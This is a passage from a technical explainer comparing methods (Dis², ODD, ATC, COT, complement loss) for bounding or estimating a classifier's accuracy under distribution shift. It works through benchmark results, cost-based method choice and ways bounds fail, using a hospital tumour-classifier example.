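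A paired t-test on the gap between true accuracy and bound gave $p = 2\times10^{-7}$ in favour of ODD, so its bounds were higher on average, but adding 3 points to every Dis² bound could also give a significant result. The evidence that ODD is less reliable than Dis² is weaker, since a split of six cases to one could arise by chance ($p = 0.125$ in a two-sided sign test). But ODD's six failures in 91 are too many for a true failure rate of 1%, if the predictions are independent. Mishra and Liu report that ODD exceeded the permitted failure rate for a small range of δ, and suspect that it sometimes overestimated the overlap.

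The improvement was largest where the classifier's accuracy was high and small where it was low. ODD's overestimates occurred mostly at intermediate accuracies, where Mishra and Liu think the overlap is hardest to judge.

Domain-adversarial training makes this problem worse, because the domain classifier then finds a large overlap even if the features have lost information needed to classify target inputs. On the logits of classifiers trained this way, ODD had a lower MAE than Dis² (7.4 points against 8.8), but also slightly lower coverage (73.3% against 75.0%) and a larger overestimation (7.4 points against 5.0). On features, coverage was 93.3% for ODD and 100% for Dis².

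Mishra and Liu also tried one language task, detecting toxic comments. The target was comments carrying the dataset's identity label "black", and the source was the rest. Accuracy fell from about 75% to about 65%. The Dis² bound was about 58% and the ODD bound about 63%, so both were valid.

### ODD and the complement loss

In the same year, Marchant and colleagues identified the opposite problem in the overlap region, where the logistic loss can make the critic agree too often when there are more than two classes. Their complement loss is meant to restore disagreement there, whereas ODD reduces it further.

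Both diagnoses can be correct because they use different standards. Marchant and colleagues compare the critic with the one that has the largest possible discrepancy. Mishra and Liu compare the bound with the true accuracy, and the largest discrepancy usually far exceeds the classifier's real loss of accuracy. The logistic loss is consistent for two classes, and their synthetic data have two classes, so inconsistency can't explain what they saw there. As source and target merge, even the best critic will disagree with the classifier on some source points, because the regions where the target is slightly denser contain many source points.

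Marchant and colleagues describe ODD's surrogate as inconsistent too, although their inconsistency theorem covers only the logistic loss and averaged cross-entropy, without domain weights. The switch at 0.62 supports their description, even for two classes. But ODD is designed not to maximize the discrepancy, so the inconsistency is a fault only for a user who wants the Dis² assumption to be as weak as possible.

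For such a user, the complement loss is the safer choice, though its bounds can be very loose. ODD better suits a user who has reason to believe that the target data don't over-represent the hard part of the overlap. Neither method removes the difficulty with domain-adversarial training, but the complement loss helps more. In Marchant and colleagues' experiments, it roughly halved the number of invalid bounds on classifiers trained this way, whereas Mishra and Liu's coverage figures correspond to 15 invalid bounds out of 60 for Dis² and 16 for ODD.

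The two methods could be combined by using the complement loss as $\ell_{\text{dis}}$ in ODD's weighted objective, but neither paper does this in its main experiments. It would change nothing for the tumour classifier, which has only two classes. With more classes, it could reduce the agreement that comes only from the logistic loss, leaving the domain weights as the main limit on the critic's disagreement in the overlap.

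## How the methods compare, and what higher coverage costs

ODD trades some coverage for bounds closer to the true accuracy. Other methods make this trade-off differently, and comparing them requires running them all on the same shifts. Rosenfeld and Garg did this in 2023 for four estimators and three forms of Dis², and Mishra and Liu repeated the comparison in 2025.

### The benchmark

Rosenfeld and Garg describe 11 image datasets. Each has one source and between two and four targets.

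| Dataset | Source | Targets | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | A newly collected set; frost, pixelation, saturation | 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | Fog, motion blur, contrast, spatter | 4 |
| Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17, Nonliving-26 | ImageNet photographs of some subclasses | Other subclasses, and newly collected photographs of both groups | 12 |
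| FMoW | Satellite images, 2002–13 | Images from 2013–16 and 2016–18 | 2 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals | 2 |
| Office-Home | Product pictures | Art, clip art, everyday photographs | 3 |
| DomainNet | Photographs | Paintings, sketches, clip art | 3 |
| VisDA | Computer-generated images of objects | Two sets of real images | 2 |

For each dataset, Rosenfeld and Garg used one standard image network, either a ResNet with 18 or 50 layers or a DenseNet with 121, all small by today's standards. They trained each network in five ways. One uses only the labelled source images. FixMatch also trains on target images that the network already classifies confidently, and BN-adapt recalculates the network's internal normalisation on target images. The other two, DANN and CDAN, are forms of domain-adversarial training. This training undermines the Dis²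 assumption, so Rosenfeld and Garg report its results separately, and all scores below exclude those results.

All estimates were computed after temperature scaling on source data. DoC uses the formula without a fitted regression, ATC uses the entropy score, and the bounds use δ = 1%.

The published coverage figures are consistent with 90 predictions, from three training methods on each of 30 shifts. The table above lists 32 shifts, including two hospital shifts, but Mishra and Liu's list of the data that Rosenfeld and Garg released has 30 shifts and no tissue slides. The scores therefore probably leave out the hospital shifts and give no direct evidence about tumour classifiers. Two-thirds of the 30 shifts come from CIFAR and ImageNet photographs.

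### The scores in 2023 and 2025

MAE and overestimation are in percentage points, and coverage is in per cent.

| Method | MAE, 2023 | MAE, 2025 | Coverage, 2023 | Coverage, 2025 | Overestimation, 2023 | Overestimation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| DoC | 10.6 | 10.5 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 12.4 | 12.3 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 6.6 | 28.9 | 28.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
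| COT | 7.0 | 7.0 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Dis², features | 28.1 | 28.4 | 100 | 100 | none | none |
| Dis², logits | 14.9 | 15.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 8.9 | 10.0 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

ATC has the lowest MAE, but seven in ten of its predictions are too high. Dis² on logits almost always gives a valid bound, but its MAE is more than twice as large. The gap between ATC and COT is too small to rank them, since each MAE has a standard error of 0.7 points.

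The 2023 columns come from the version published at NeurIPS. In their June 2023 preprint, Rosenfeld and Garg gave slightly different figures, such as 30.0% coverage and 8.4 points of overestimation for ATC. MAE changed most for Dis² without the sampling term, rising from 8.3 to 8.9 points.

Mishra and Liu's rerun used downloaded representations that Rosenfeld and Garg's networks had computed, so both columns describe the same networks and nearly the same predictions. The rerun shows that others can reproduce the calculations, but it isn't independent evidence about new classifiers. The MAEs of the four estimators, which don't use a critic, changed by at most 0.1 points. Dis² without the sampling term depends on how well the critics train, and it had 29 invalid predictions in the rerun instead of 22.

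### How far each method is too high or too low

The earlier identity splits each MAE into overestimates and underestimates, and their difference is the mean signed error. For the published 2023 figures, in points:

| Method | From overestimates | From underestimates | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.7 | 0.2 | +10.6 |
| DoC | 10.3 | 0.2 | +10.1 |
| ATC | 5.9 | 0.8 | +5.1 |
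| COT | 6.4 | 0.6 | +5.8 |
| Dis², features | 0 | 28.1 | −28.1 |
| Dis², logits | 0.0 | 14.9 | −14.9 |
| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 1.9 | 7.0 | −5.1 |

Almost all the error of average confidence and DoC comes from overestimating accuracy. On average, ATC overestimates accuracy by as much as Dis² without the sampling term underestimates it.

The published standard errors also show how much the errors vary from shift to shift. ATC's standard error of 0.7 points over 90 predictions implies a standard deviation of about 6.6 points for its absolute errors. Its mean squared error is then about 6.65² + 6.6², where 6.65 is the mean absolute error. Subtracting the squared mean signed error leaves a variance of about 62, so the signed errors have a standard deviation of about 8 points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for COT, 10 for Dis² on logits and 11 for Dis² without the sampling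 term.

Dis² is therefore valid more often because its predictions are lower, not because they follow the true accuracy more closely. Subtracting a constant from every ATC estimate would leave the standard deviation of the errors at 8 points, so a lowered ATC estimate might also serve as a bound.

Without the sampling term, Dis²'s predictions were too low by an average of 5.1 points in 2023 and 5.0 in the 2025 rerun, so they did not rise overall. They were more scattered in the rerun, with both overestimates and underestimates contributing more to the MAE.

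### Changing δ or dropping the sampling term

The simplest way to move a Dis² bound is to change δ. Rosenfeld and Garg also ran the logit version with δ = 0.1%. All 90 bounds were then valid, and the MAE rose from 15.0 to 17.4 points. (Their appendix, the source of these two figures, differs slightly from the main table.)

We can estimate the average size of the sampling term from this rise, because the term is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. Lowering $\delta$ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the term by 1.22, so if the extra 22% is 2.4 points, the whole term averages about 10.7 points. The signed errors lead to a similar estimate, since the bound is 14.9 points too low with the term and 5.1 without it, a difference of 9.8. The allowance for small samples therefore makes up about two-thirds of the bound's average distance from the true accuracy.

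Increasing δ to 10% shrinks the term by 29%, which raises the average bound by about 3 points and should bring the MAE down to about 12. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, the share of invalid bounds never exceeded δ, so coverage at δ = 10% was at least 90%.

Dropping the term is the same as setting δ to 1, since ln 1 is zero, and the theorem then provides no guarantee. The result is an estimate that tends to be low.

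A hospital with 10,000 patches from each side of the shift has a sampling term of 3.4 points at δ = 1%. Its bound would usually be closer to the true accuracy than those in the benchmark, but it can't assume the same 98.9% coverage, which depended on a sampling term three times as large. Larger samples prevent some failures by reducing measurement error, but they can't correct a critic whose true discrepancy is too small.

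### Restricting the critic

Switching the critic's input from features to logits lowers the MAE by 13 points and makes one bound in 90 invalid. A more gradual way to restrict the critic is to keep only some of the features' principal components, the directions along which the features vary most. Rosenfeld and Garg kept all of them, then a quarter, and so on down to 1/128. For a network with 2,048 features, that leaves between 16 and 2,048 numbers per image.

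With fewer components the bounds rose, and eventually many became invalid. Principal components are a crude choice because they retain whatever varies most, whether or not it matters for classification. A critic on the logits can always copy the classifier, but a critic on only a few components may be unable to, and then it has difficulty agreeing with the classifier even on source images.

Rosenfeld and Garg noticed this difficulty during training. With enough components, a critic quickly reached its highest agreement with the classifier on the source. With too few, its agreement rose slowly and unevenly. They turned this observation into a "validity score", which requires no target labels. Let $a_i$ be the critic's agreement with the classifier on source data after the $i$-th pass through the training data, and let $m$ be the pass with the highest agreement. The score is

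$$\frac{a_m}{a_1+\sum_{i=2}^{m}\left|a_i-a_{i-1}\right|}.$$

Suppose the agreement after successive passes is 60%, 80%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 95%. The denominator is 60 + 20 + 10 + 20 + 5 + 10 = 125, so the score is 95/125, or 0.76. If the agreement had climbed from 60% to 95% without falling, the score would be 1, however long the climb took. The score therefore reflects reversals but not slowness, although Rosenfeld and Garg describe both as warning signs. They say the score was the first measure they tried and expect that others could improve it.

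Higher scores went with lower, safer bounds, in a roughly linear relationship. Rosenfeld and Garg computed bounds with different numbers of components and kept those whose score exceeded a threshold:

| Bounds kept | MAE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dis² on logits, for comparison | 15 | 99% |
| Score above 0.95 | 14 | 96% |
| Score above 0.9 | 13 | 88% |
| Score above 0.8 | 10 | 73% |

The gains are small relative to the coverage lost. Dropping the sampling term from the logit bound does better than the last row on both counts, and δ = 10% should do better than the row above it. Rosenfeld and Garg also appear to count every bound that passes the threshold, so one shift can contribute several bounds. A hospital has to report a single figure, so it would need a rule for choosing among them. The score is more useful as a warning that a critic has too little information than as a way to tune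 the bound.

### Lowering an estimate by a learned amount

If ATC usually overestimates accuracy, one can subtract a fixed margin from its estimates. In the earlier made-up example, method A overestimated accuracy at five hospitals by 1, 2, 5, 9 and 13 points. Subtracting 13 points from each prediction makes all five valid, with an MAE of 7 points, about half that of method B.

But choosing this correction requires the true accuracies at all five hospitals. A fair test sets the correction using four hospitals and applies it to the fifth. When the hospital with the 13-point error is left out, the largest error among the others is 9 points, so the corrected prediction is still 4 points too high. When any other hospital is left out, the correction is 13 points, which is enough. Coverage therefore falls to four out of five, and the failure occurs at the hospital where the classifier is least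 accurate.

Rosenfeld and Garg adjusted the estimators to aim for a target coverage and tested them on held-out datasets. For each dataset, they used all the others to learn either an amount to subtract or a factor to multiply by, then applied it to that dataset's shifts. The table shows the results for subtraction, with the unadjusted Dis² bounds at the end.

| Method | Coverage aimed for | MAE | Coverage achieved | Overestimation |
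|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 90% | 11.7 | 90.0% | 7.2 |
| ATC | 95% | 15.0 | 94.4% | 8.8 |
| ATC | 99% | 30.9 | 97.8% | 12.7 |
| COT | 90% | 11.5 | 87.8% | 4.9 |
| COT | 95% | 14.0 | 94.4% | 6.5 |
| COT | 99% | 23.2 | 95.6% | 4.8 |
| Dis², no sampling term | 90% | 15.9 | 88.9% | 2.1 |
| Dis², no sampling term | 95% | 16.9 | 93.3% | 1.0 |
| Dis², no sampling term | 99% | 19.7 | 98.9% | 1.7 |
| Dis², δ = 1% | – | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
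| Dis², δ = 0.1% | – | 17.4 | 100% | none |

Applying the identity to these scores gives the approximate size of the correction subtracted from the predictions. For ATC, it was about 15 points when targeting 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 35 for 99%. The correction grows fastest over the last few points of coverage because they depend on the few shifts where ATC fails badly. Since the correction is constant, it lowers every other prediction by the same amount.

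Rosenfeld and Garg write that the adjustments give the estimators a higher MAE than Dis². Their table supports this for average confidence and DoC, and for every method at the 99% level. It doesn't support it for COT with a subtraction at 90% or 95%, or for ATC at 90%. At 95%, COT with a subtraction has an MAE one point lower than Dis² but makes four more invalid predictions out of 90. The paper's weaker claim, that no adjusted estimator beats Dis² on both MAE and coverage, holds.

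When the adjusted estimators overestimate accuracy, the error is also larger than for Dis². Shifted ATC at the 95% level has the same MAE as Dis², but its five invalid predictions are 8.8 points too high on average, far more than the error in the one invalid Dis² bound.

Multiplying worked less well than subtracting for all four estimators at the 90% and 95% levels. For example, with COT at 90%, multiplying gave an MAE of 15.0 points and subtracting gave 11.5. This may be because multiplying by a factor below 1 lowers the highest predictions most, and those usually need the least correction.

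A constant correction also worked less well than the sampling term, which is large only when the samples are small. When a constant replaced the sampling term in Dis², the MAE at 98.9% coverage rose from 15.0 to 19.7 points.

To correct an ATC estimate, a hospital needs true accuracies for other shifts, and the size of the correction depends on which shifts they are. In the earlier benchmark of 20 animal collections, 18 had mild shifts, and ATC was 1.3 points too high on each of those. Subtracting 1.3 points from every estimate would give 90% coverage on that benchmark, but the estimate for the collection with only new breeds would still be almost 25 points too high.

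Rosenfeld and Garg argue that Dis² bounds and shifted estimates fail for different reasons. If the Dis² assumption holds, a bound fails only because of an unlucky sample, and new samples would probably give a valid one. A shifted estimate makes no allowance for sampling, so it would fail on the same shifts again however much data one collected. They conclude that the older estimators are unsuitable for some shifts. But if the Dis² assumption is false, a Dis² bound can also fail repeatedly, however large the samples.

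### Choosing a method by cost

The weighted penalty described earlier also gives a way to choose between these methods. If each point of overestimation costs $k$ times as much as a point of underestimation, the average cost per shift is

$$k\,(1-c)\,O + c\,U.$$

For three of the methods, the published 2023 figures give these costs:

| Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 18.4 | 59.4 |
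| Dis², logits, no sampling term | 8.9 | 12.6 | 25.8 |
| Dis², logits | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

ATC has the lowest loss if $k$ is below about 1.6, Dis² without the sampling term has the lowest from there to about 4.2, and the full bound has the lowest above that. The two limits are 1.4 and 4.8 on the June 2023 figures, and 2.0 and 3.1 on the 2025 rerun. A hospital that considers overestimates ten times as harmful as underestimates should use the full bound on any of these figures. One that considers them four times as harmful should use the full bound on the 2025 figures, but Dis² without the sampling term on the other two sets.

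The full bound's cost barely changes with $k$ because its only failure was very small, which may have been luck. But even if the bound had been 20 points too high in that case, its cost at $k$ = 10 would be 17.1, still well below the others. We can't settle the choice between logits and features from these data. Features have a lower cost than logits only when $k$ exceeds about 11,000 on the 2023 figures and about 700 on the rerun, and both thresholds depend on the size of a single failure.

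The full bound, with 99% coverage, already has the lowest average penalty when $k$ is 5. Someone who knew how likely each accuracy was would minimise the expected penalty by making a prediction that is valid with probability $k/(1+k)$, which is 80% for $k$ = 4 and reaches 99% only for $k$ = 99. The full bound does best at a much smaller $k$ because the other two methods have coverages of 29% and 76%, and nothing in the table lies between 76% and 99%.

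The best choice of method changes if the comparison includes methods that fill this gap. On the figures in Rosenfeld and Garg's appendix, COT shifted to aim for 90% coverage is then the best choice for $k$ between about 4 and 7. On the rerun's figures, ODD is the best choice for $k$ between about 2 and 20, and Dis² without the sampling term is never the best choice.

These limits assume that harm grows in proportion to the error. A hospital that requires 65% accuracy is not harmed by predicting 80% for a classifier whose true accuracy is 70%, but a much smaller overestimate can do harm if the true accuracy is 64%. The limits also use harm averaged over the benchmark's mixture of mild and severe shifts. ATC's overestimates are largest on severe shifts, so a hospital that expects one should switch to a bound at a lower $k$ than the table suggests.

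### Text and large pretrained models

The 2023 comparison included no text datasets. Mishra and Liu added one shift in online comments, on which the Dis² and ODD bounds were both valid, but one shift is too few to estimate coverage on text. The classifier was a linear layer on sentence representations from BERT, a 2018 language model, and the validation set had about 9,000 comments, split evenly between two classes. If the source and target samples were each that size, the sampling term was 3.6 points, about half of the 7-point gap between the Dis² bound and the true accuracy.

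*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the agreement method to large pretrained models, often called foundation models. The method relies on source and target performance lying along a line, which also holds for foundation models on several shifts in question answering and image classification. It still requires comparing the predictions of several models.

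A large pretrained model can also help estimate a smaller classifier's accuracy. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use CLIP or SigLIP, which are trained to match images with text. These models can classify an image by comparing it with the name of each class. The comparisons give nearly equal probabilities for all classes, so Li and colleagues first choose a temperature that brings these probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's on the target images. They then average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model, and measure how well the classifier matches this average.

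Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a husky a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "husky", and the rescaled CLIP gives 0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 0.53 for the classifier and 0.47 for CLIP, the average is 0.57 for "wolf" and 0.43 for "husky". "Wolf" still has the higher average because the classifier's confident mistake is included in it. The match between the classifier's probabilities and the average is 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.43, or 0.56. If CLIP had given 0.8 for "wolf", the match would be 0.78. The predicted error is the share of target images whose match falls below a threshold set on labelled source data.

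On ten image benchmarks, the method had an average MAE of 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP, compared with 6.7 for COTT, the thresholded version of COT. Using an outside model therefore brought little or no improvement on average. The classifiers under test were again mostly ResNets and DenseNets. Li and colleagues score the methods by MAE and do not include Dis² in the comparison.

Language models raise a further difficulty if the shift involves something that the text doesn't reveal. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing methods deal only with the part that a model can observe, and derives a bound that allows for the rest. With target labels, one can use the bound to infer the hidden variables' strength, so a user without labels presumably has to assume a value for it, much as with λ in the older bounds.

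A few labels can make a large difference. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) presents SSME, which combines the outputs of several classifiers on 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples. The tests include classifiers built from large language models. On average over the tasks, SSME reduced the error in estimating accuracy by a factor of 5.6 compared with using the 20 labels alone, while the next best method on each dataset reduced it by a factor of 2.0. For a classifier with 70% accuracy, an estimate from 20 random labels alone is off by about 8 percentage points on average. If the factor of 5.6 applied there, SSME's estimate would be off by about 1.4 points.

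The same arithmetic gives the number of labelled target images needed to match the scores in the main comparison. At 70% accuracy, labelling 30 random target images gives an average error of 6.6 points, about the same as ATC's, and the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Labelling 104 images and applying Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 1% gives a lower bound that is on average 14.9 points below the true accuracy, which equals the MAE of Dis² on logits. The bound from labels needs no assumption about the shift.

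## Finding out when a bound fails

A Dis² bound can fail because of an unlucky sample. Otherwise, it fails when the classifier loses more accuracy in the shift than the critic's disagreement implies. The bound itself doesn't show this, but there are often signs of the known causes elsewhere, such as the classifier's training method or a new edition of the labelling guidelines.

### Domain-adversarial training

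Domain-adversarial training makes source and target features similar by training the network to defeat a discriminator, a small classifier that predicts from the features whether an input comes from the source or the target. This also weakens every critic, because any critic can be turned into a discriminator.

The discriminator guesses "source" where the critic and the classifier agree, and "target" where they disagree. It is then right on a share $1-\epsilon_S(h,h')$ of source inputs and $\epsilon_T(h,h')$ of target inputs. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

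$$\frac{1}{2}\left[1-\epsilon_S(h,h')\right]+\frac{1}{2}\,\epsilon_T(h,h') = \frac{1+\Delta(h,h')}{2}.$$

A critic with a discrepancy of 26 points, as in the earlier worked example, gives a discriminator that is right 63% of the time. If no such discriminator is more than 55% accurate after training, then no critic has a discrepancy above 10 points. The classifier's accuracy can still fall by more than that, because the fall depends on the target labels, which this training doesn't use.

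In the blue tint example, the best linear critic labelled every tinted patch as normal. Its discrepancy was 50 points, so the matching discriminator had an accuracy of 75%. Suppose domain-adversarial training removes the tint from the features and gives the tumour scores the same distribution at both hospitals. Every critic then disagrees with the classifier equally often at both hospitals, so the largest discrepancy is zero. With a source error of 7% and 10,000 patches from each hospital, the bound at δ = 1% is 89.6%. If the true accuracy is still 70%, the bound is almost 20 points too high. The training may instead have raised the accuracy, but the bound would still be 89.6%.

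The table compares classifiers trained in this way with the rest, using figures from the June 2023 preprint by Rosenfeld and Garg. Coverage is in per cent, and MAE and overestimation are in points.

| Method | Coverage, other training | Coverage, domain-adversarial | MAE, domain-adversarial | Overestimation, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2 | 1.7 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
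| ATC | 30.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| COT | 25.6 | 18.3 | 8.1 | 9.7 |
| Dis², features | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | none |
| Dis², logits | 98.9 | 75.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 |

After domain-adversarial training, a quarter of the Dis² bounds with critics on the logits exceeded the true accuracy, by 5.3 points on average. Estimators such as ATC and COT also overestimated accuracy more often after this training, so switching to them doesn't solve the problem. Giving the critic the features instead seems to help. All of those bounds were valid, probably because the features still contained differences between source and target that the logits had lost. Their MAE was 9 points lower than with other training.

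The simplest way to detect this problem is to ask how the developer trained the classifier. If nobody knows, the hospital can train two domain classifiers, one on the raw images and one on the logits. If the first can easily distinguish the hospitals and the second can't, the logits have lost information that a critic might need. This result is only a warning, because ordinary training can also discard differences that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

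### Deliberately altered target data

The argument that nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail is not convincing if somebody chose the inputs for that purpose. Marchant and colleagues altered 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images to make the classifier fail, on eight datasets. The larger the altered share, the more the bounds underestimated the true error.

Their results for Entity-13, where the target photographs show new subclasses of 13 broad classes, illustrate the pattern. All figures are percentages.

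| Share of images altered | True accuracy | Bound, logistic loss | Bound, complement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5 | 51.6 | 55.8 |
| 12.5 | 48.1 | 55.9 | 55.4 |
| 25 | 42.9 | 57.6 | 57.2 |
| 50 | 30.3 | 55.1 | 53.0 |

True accuracy fell by 23 points, but the bounds hardly changed. The complement-loss bound was already 2.3 points too high on the unaltered photographs. Since Marchant and colleagues computed each bound only once, the differences between the two losses in this table mean little.

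Across all the shifts tested, the complement loss reportedly gave the fewest invalid bounds, whatever share of the data was altered. On the four CIFAR-10 shifts, for example, the logistic bounds were all valid with 12.5% of the images altered, but three were invalid at 25% and all four at 50%. With the complement loss, all four were valid up to 25% and one was invalid at 50%, so a better loss raises the share at which bounds start to fail but doesn't prevent failure.

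A user can't count on the critic's discrepancy as a warning. In the table, the bounds at 50% were within 4 points of those at 0%. The user therefore has to consider whether anyone gains when the classifier is wrong. A hospital has little reason to suspect that somebody prepared its slides to mislead the classifier, but a bank that screens payments for fraud has reason to suspect deception, so it shouldn't rely on Dis² alone.

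### A changed labelling rule

The derivation of Dis² assumes one labelling rule for both distributions. If the source follows a rule $y_S$ and the target a rule $y_T$, its first equation gains a term:

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta(h,y_S) + \left[\epsilon_T(h,y_T)-\epsilon_T(h,y_S)\right].$$

The term in brackets is the change in target error that comes from the new labels alone. A critic's disagreement with the classifier cannot measure this change, because a critic is given only inputs and the classifier's predictions.

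In the earlier example of pathologists who count small clusters of tumour cells, both hospitals had the same patches. The bracket was 10 points and every discrepancy was zero, so the Dis² bound was invalid. More unlabelled patches would not have helped. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* reaches the same conclusion for prediction sets.

The rule linking inputs to labels can also change at random. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example where the input distribution stays the same but random errors corrupt the target labels, regardless of the input. These errors limit the accuracy any classifier can reach when judged by those labels, and again the change cannot be detected from the inputs.

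A faulty database changes the rule in another way, by altering the relation between recorded inputs and labels. In the music streaming example from Leest and colleagues, a step that matches users to their listening events fails and fills in zeros. Zero activity in the old data meant that a user had stopped listening, but many users with a zero in the new data are still active and likely to stay.

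In this case the inputs do change, and Dis² may account for the fault. Suppose 10% of users really are inactive and all of them leave, while everyone else stays. The classifier predicts "leave" for every zero and is always right. The fault then writes zeros into half of all records, so 55% of users have a zero and accuracy falls to 55%. A critic that always predicts "stay" disagrees with the classifier on 10% of the source and 55% of the target. This discrepancy of 45 points equals the loss of accuracy. A changed rule is therefore most dangerous when the inputs look the same as before.

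The signs that a bound may have failed lie outside the unlabelled data. If the label definition has changed, they include new guidelines, different annotators and a different waiting period before a case counts as positive. To detect a faulty database, Leest and colleagues suggest monitoring the pipeline, where a broken step may appear as an out-of-date table or a record of failed matches.

### A sample that doesn't represent later use

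A Dis² bound applies to the distribution from which the unlabelled target sample came. If the hospital later uses the classifier on a different mix of patches, a bound that was correct for the sample may no longer hold.

Suppose a classifier is right on 75% of patches from routine slides and 40% of patches from tissue frozen during an operation. Frozen tissue makes up 10% of the patches the hospital collects in January, so the classifier's accuracy on the distribution they come from is 71.5%, and a lower bound of 62.6% is valid. By autumn, half the patches come from frozen tissue and the accuracy is 57.5%, so the bound is no longer valid, even though nobody made a mistake in January.

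Users can often detect this problem without labels by training a domain classifier to tell the January patches from recent ones. If it does clearly better than chance on held-out patches, the mix of inputs has changed and the hospital should compute a new bound. Leest and colleagues describe monitoring systems that divide incoming data into daily or weekly batches.

Each recalculation also adds another chance of an unlucky sample. The total risk over 52 weekly bounds stays at or below 1% if each bound uses δ = 0.01/52. With 10,000 patches from each side, this smaller δ raises the sampling term from 3.4 to 4.6 points.

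The sampling term also assumes independent patches, but patches from one patient resemble each other, so a sample can contain less information than its size suggests. If 10,000 target patches come from 20 patients, 500 from each, only the patients are independent. Treating each patient's average as one observation gives a sampling term of 34 points at δ = 1%, even with 10,000 independent source patches. The hospital should therefore count patients, scanners and dates as well as patches.

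### Testing the assumption with target labels

Researchers who have target labels can test the Dis² assumption on a given shift. Rosenfeld and Garg derive the test by reversing their main proof. Suppose the assumption is false, so that the classifier loses more accuracy than the critic's discrepancy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured target error satisfies

$$\hat\epsilon_T(h) > \hat\epsilon_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')-\sqrt{\frac{2(n_S+n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{n_S n_T}}.$$

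If the measured error is at or below the right-hand side, either the assumption is true or the samples were unlucky in a way that has probability at most δ.

The last term, the margin of the test, is larger than the sampling term of the bound at the same δ because each target patch now affects both the measured error and the critic's disagreement. Each patch therefore contributes −1, 0 or +1, divided by $n_T$, which doubles the width of its range in Hoeffding's inequality.

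The earlier worked example had a source error of 8% and a discrepancy of 26 points, so the assumption was that accuracy stays at or above 66%. The table shows what the test can establish at δ = 10⁻⁶ with 10,000 source patches. The last column applies the same inequality in the opposite direction, which can show that the assumption is false.

| Labelled target patches | Margin | Assumption shown true if measured accuracy is at least | Assumption shown false if measured accuracy is below |
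|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.4 points | 73.4% | 58.6% |
| 500 | 24.1 points | 90.1% | 41.9% |

If the true accuracy is 70%, the assumption is true, but the classifier would usually fail the first test even with 10,000 labels. Failing the test therefore doesn't show whether the assumption is false or is true by less than the margin. Telling these cases apart requires a larger sample, and Rosenfeld and Garg note that, for any given shift, one can determine whether the assumption holds with enough samples.

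The first test used δ = 10⁻⁶ and covered classifiers without domain-adversarial training. It excluded shifts with fewer than 500 target samples, where the margin would be very large. The test confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of the remaining shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. These percentages are consistent with 39 and 18 cases out of 70. At this δ, the probability that any of 70 tests confirms a false assumption is below one in 10,000.

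These results are strong evidence that the assumption is often true, but they come mainly from loose bounds. To pass the test, a classifier's accuracy must exceed the accuracy its critic implies by at least the margin. Critics on features usually have larger discrepancies, which helps to explain why the test confirmed the assumption for twice as many of them. Three-quarters of the cases remain undecided for the logits, which Rosenfeld and Garg recommend.

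This test needs target labels, and a hospital that has them can measure the accuracy directly. The test is therefore more useful for checking the assumption on past shifts, such as earlier moves of the classifier to other hospitals. But passing the test at one hospital doesn't show that the assumption will hold at the next.

### Labelling a small random sample

Suppose the hospital labels 200 randomly chosen target patches and the classifier is right on 140 of them. Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 1% gives a lower bound of

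$$0.70-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2\times 200}} = 0.593.$$

The accuracy is therefore at least 59.3%, with 99% probability over the choice of patches. The exact binomial calculation raises the bound to about 62%. In the worked example, Dis² needed 10,000 labelled source patches and 10,000 unlabelled target patches to give a bound of 62.6%. If the measured accuracy is 70%, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound with 421 target labels, and the exact calculation gives it with about 240.

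The bound computed from labelled patches remains valid after domain-adversarial training. It also accounts for altered inputs and new labelling rules if the labelled patches include them, and it approaches the true accuracy as the number of labels grows. More data can raise the Dis² bound only to 66%, because the critic's discrepancy stays at 26 percentage points.

The number of labels needed depends on the gap between the measured accuracy and the required accuracy. If the measured accuracy is 70%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 58 labels when the hospital requires 50% and 922 when it requires 65%. A few dozen labels are therefore often worth collecting when the classifier probably exceeds the requirement by a wide margin. When the margin is narrow, the Dis² bound is likely to be too loose to settle the question, so collecting many labels may be the only way to decide.

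*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (2026) covers a related question, whether an adapted model is better than the original on the target. It calls a direct check on labelled target data "an essential comparator" for any method that uses target labels to estimate how far the labelling rule has changed. Such a method should have to outperform the direct check with the same number of labels.

Comparing two classifiers takes more labels than measuring the accuracy of one. The difference between their errors on each patch can be −1, 0 or +1, and this wider range doubles the allowance for sampling error. If the hospital tests 10 alternatives against its present classifier on the same 200 labels, *Certifying Whether to Adapt* gives an allowance of 26 points at δ = 1%, so the hospital could be certain only of a very large improvement.

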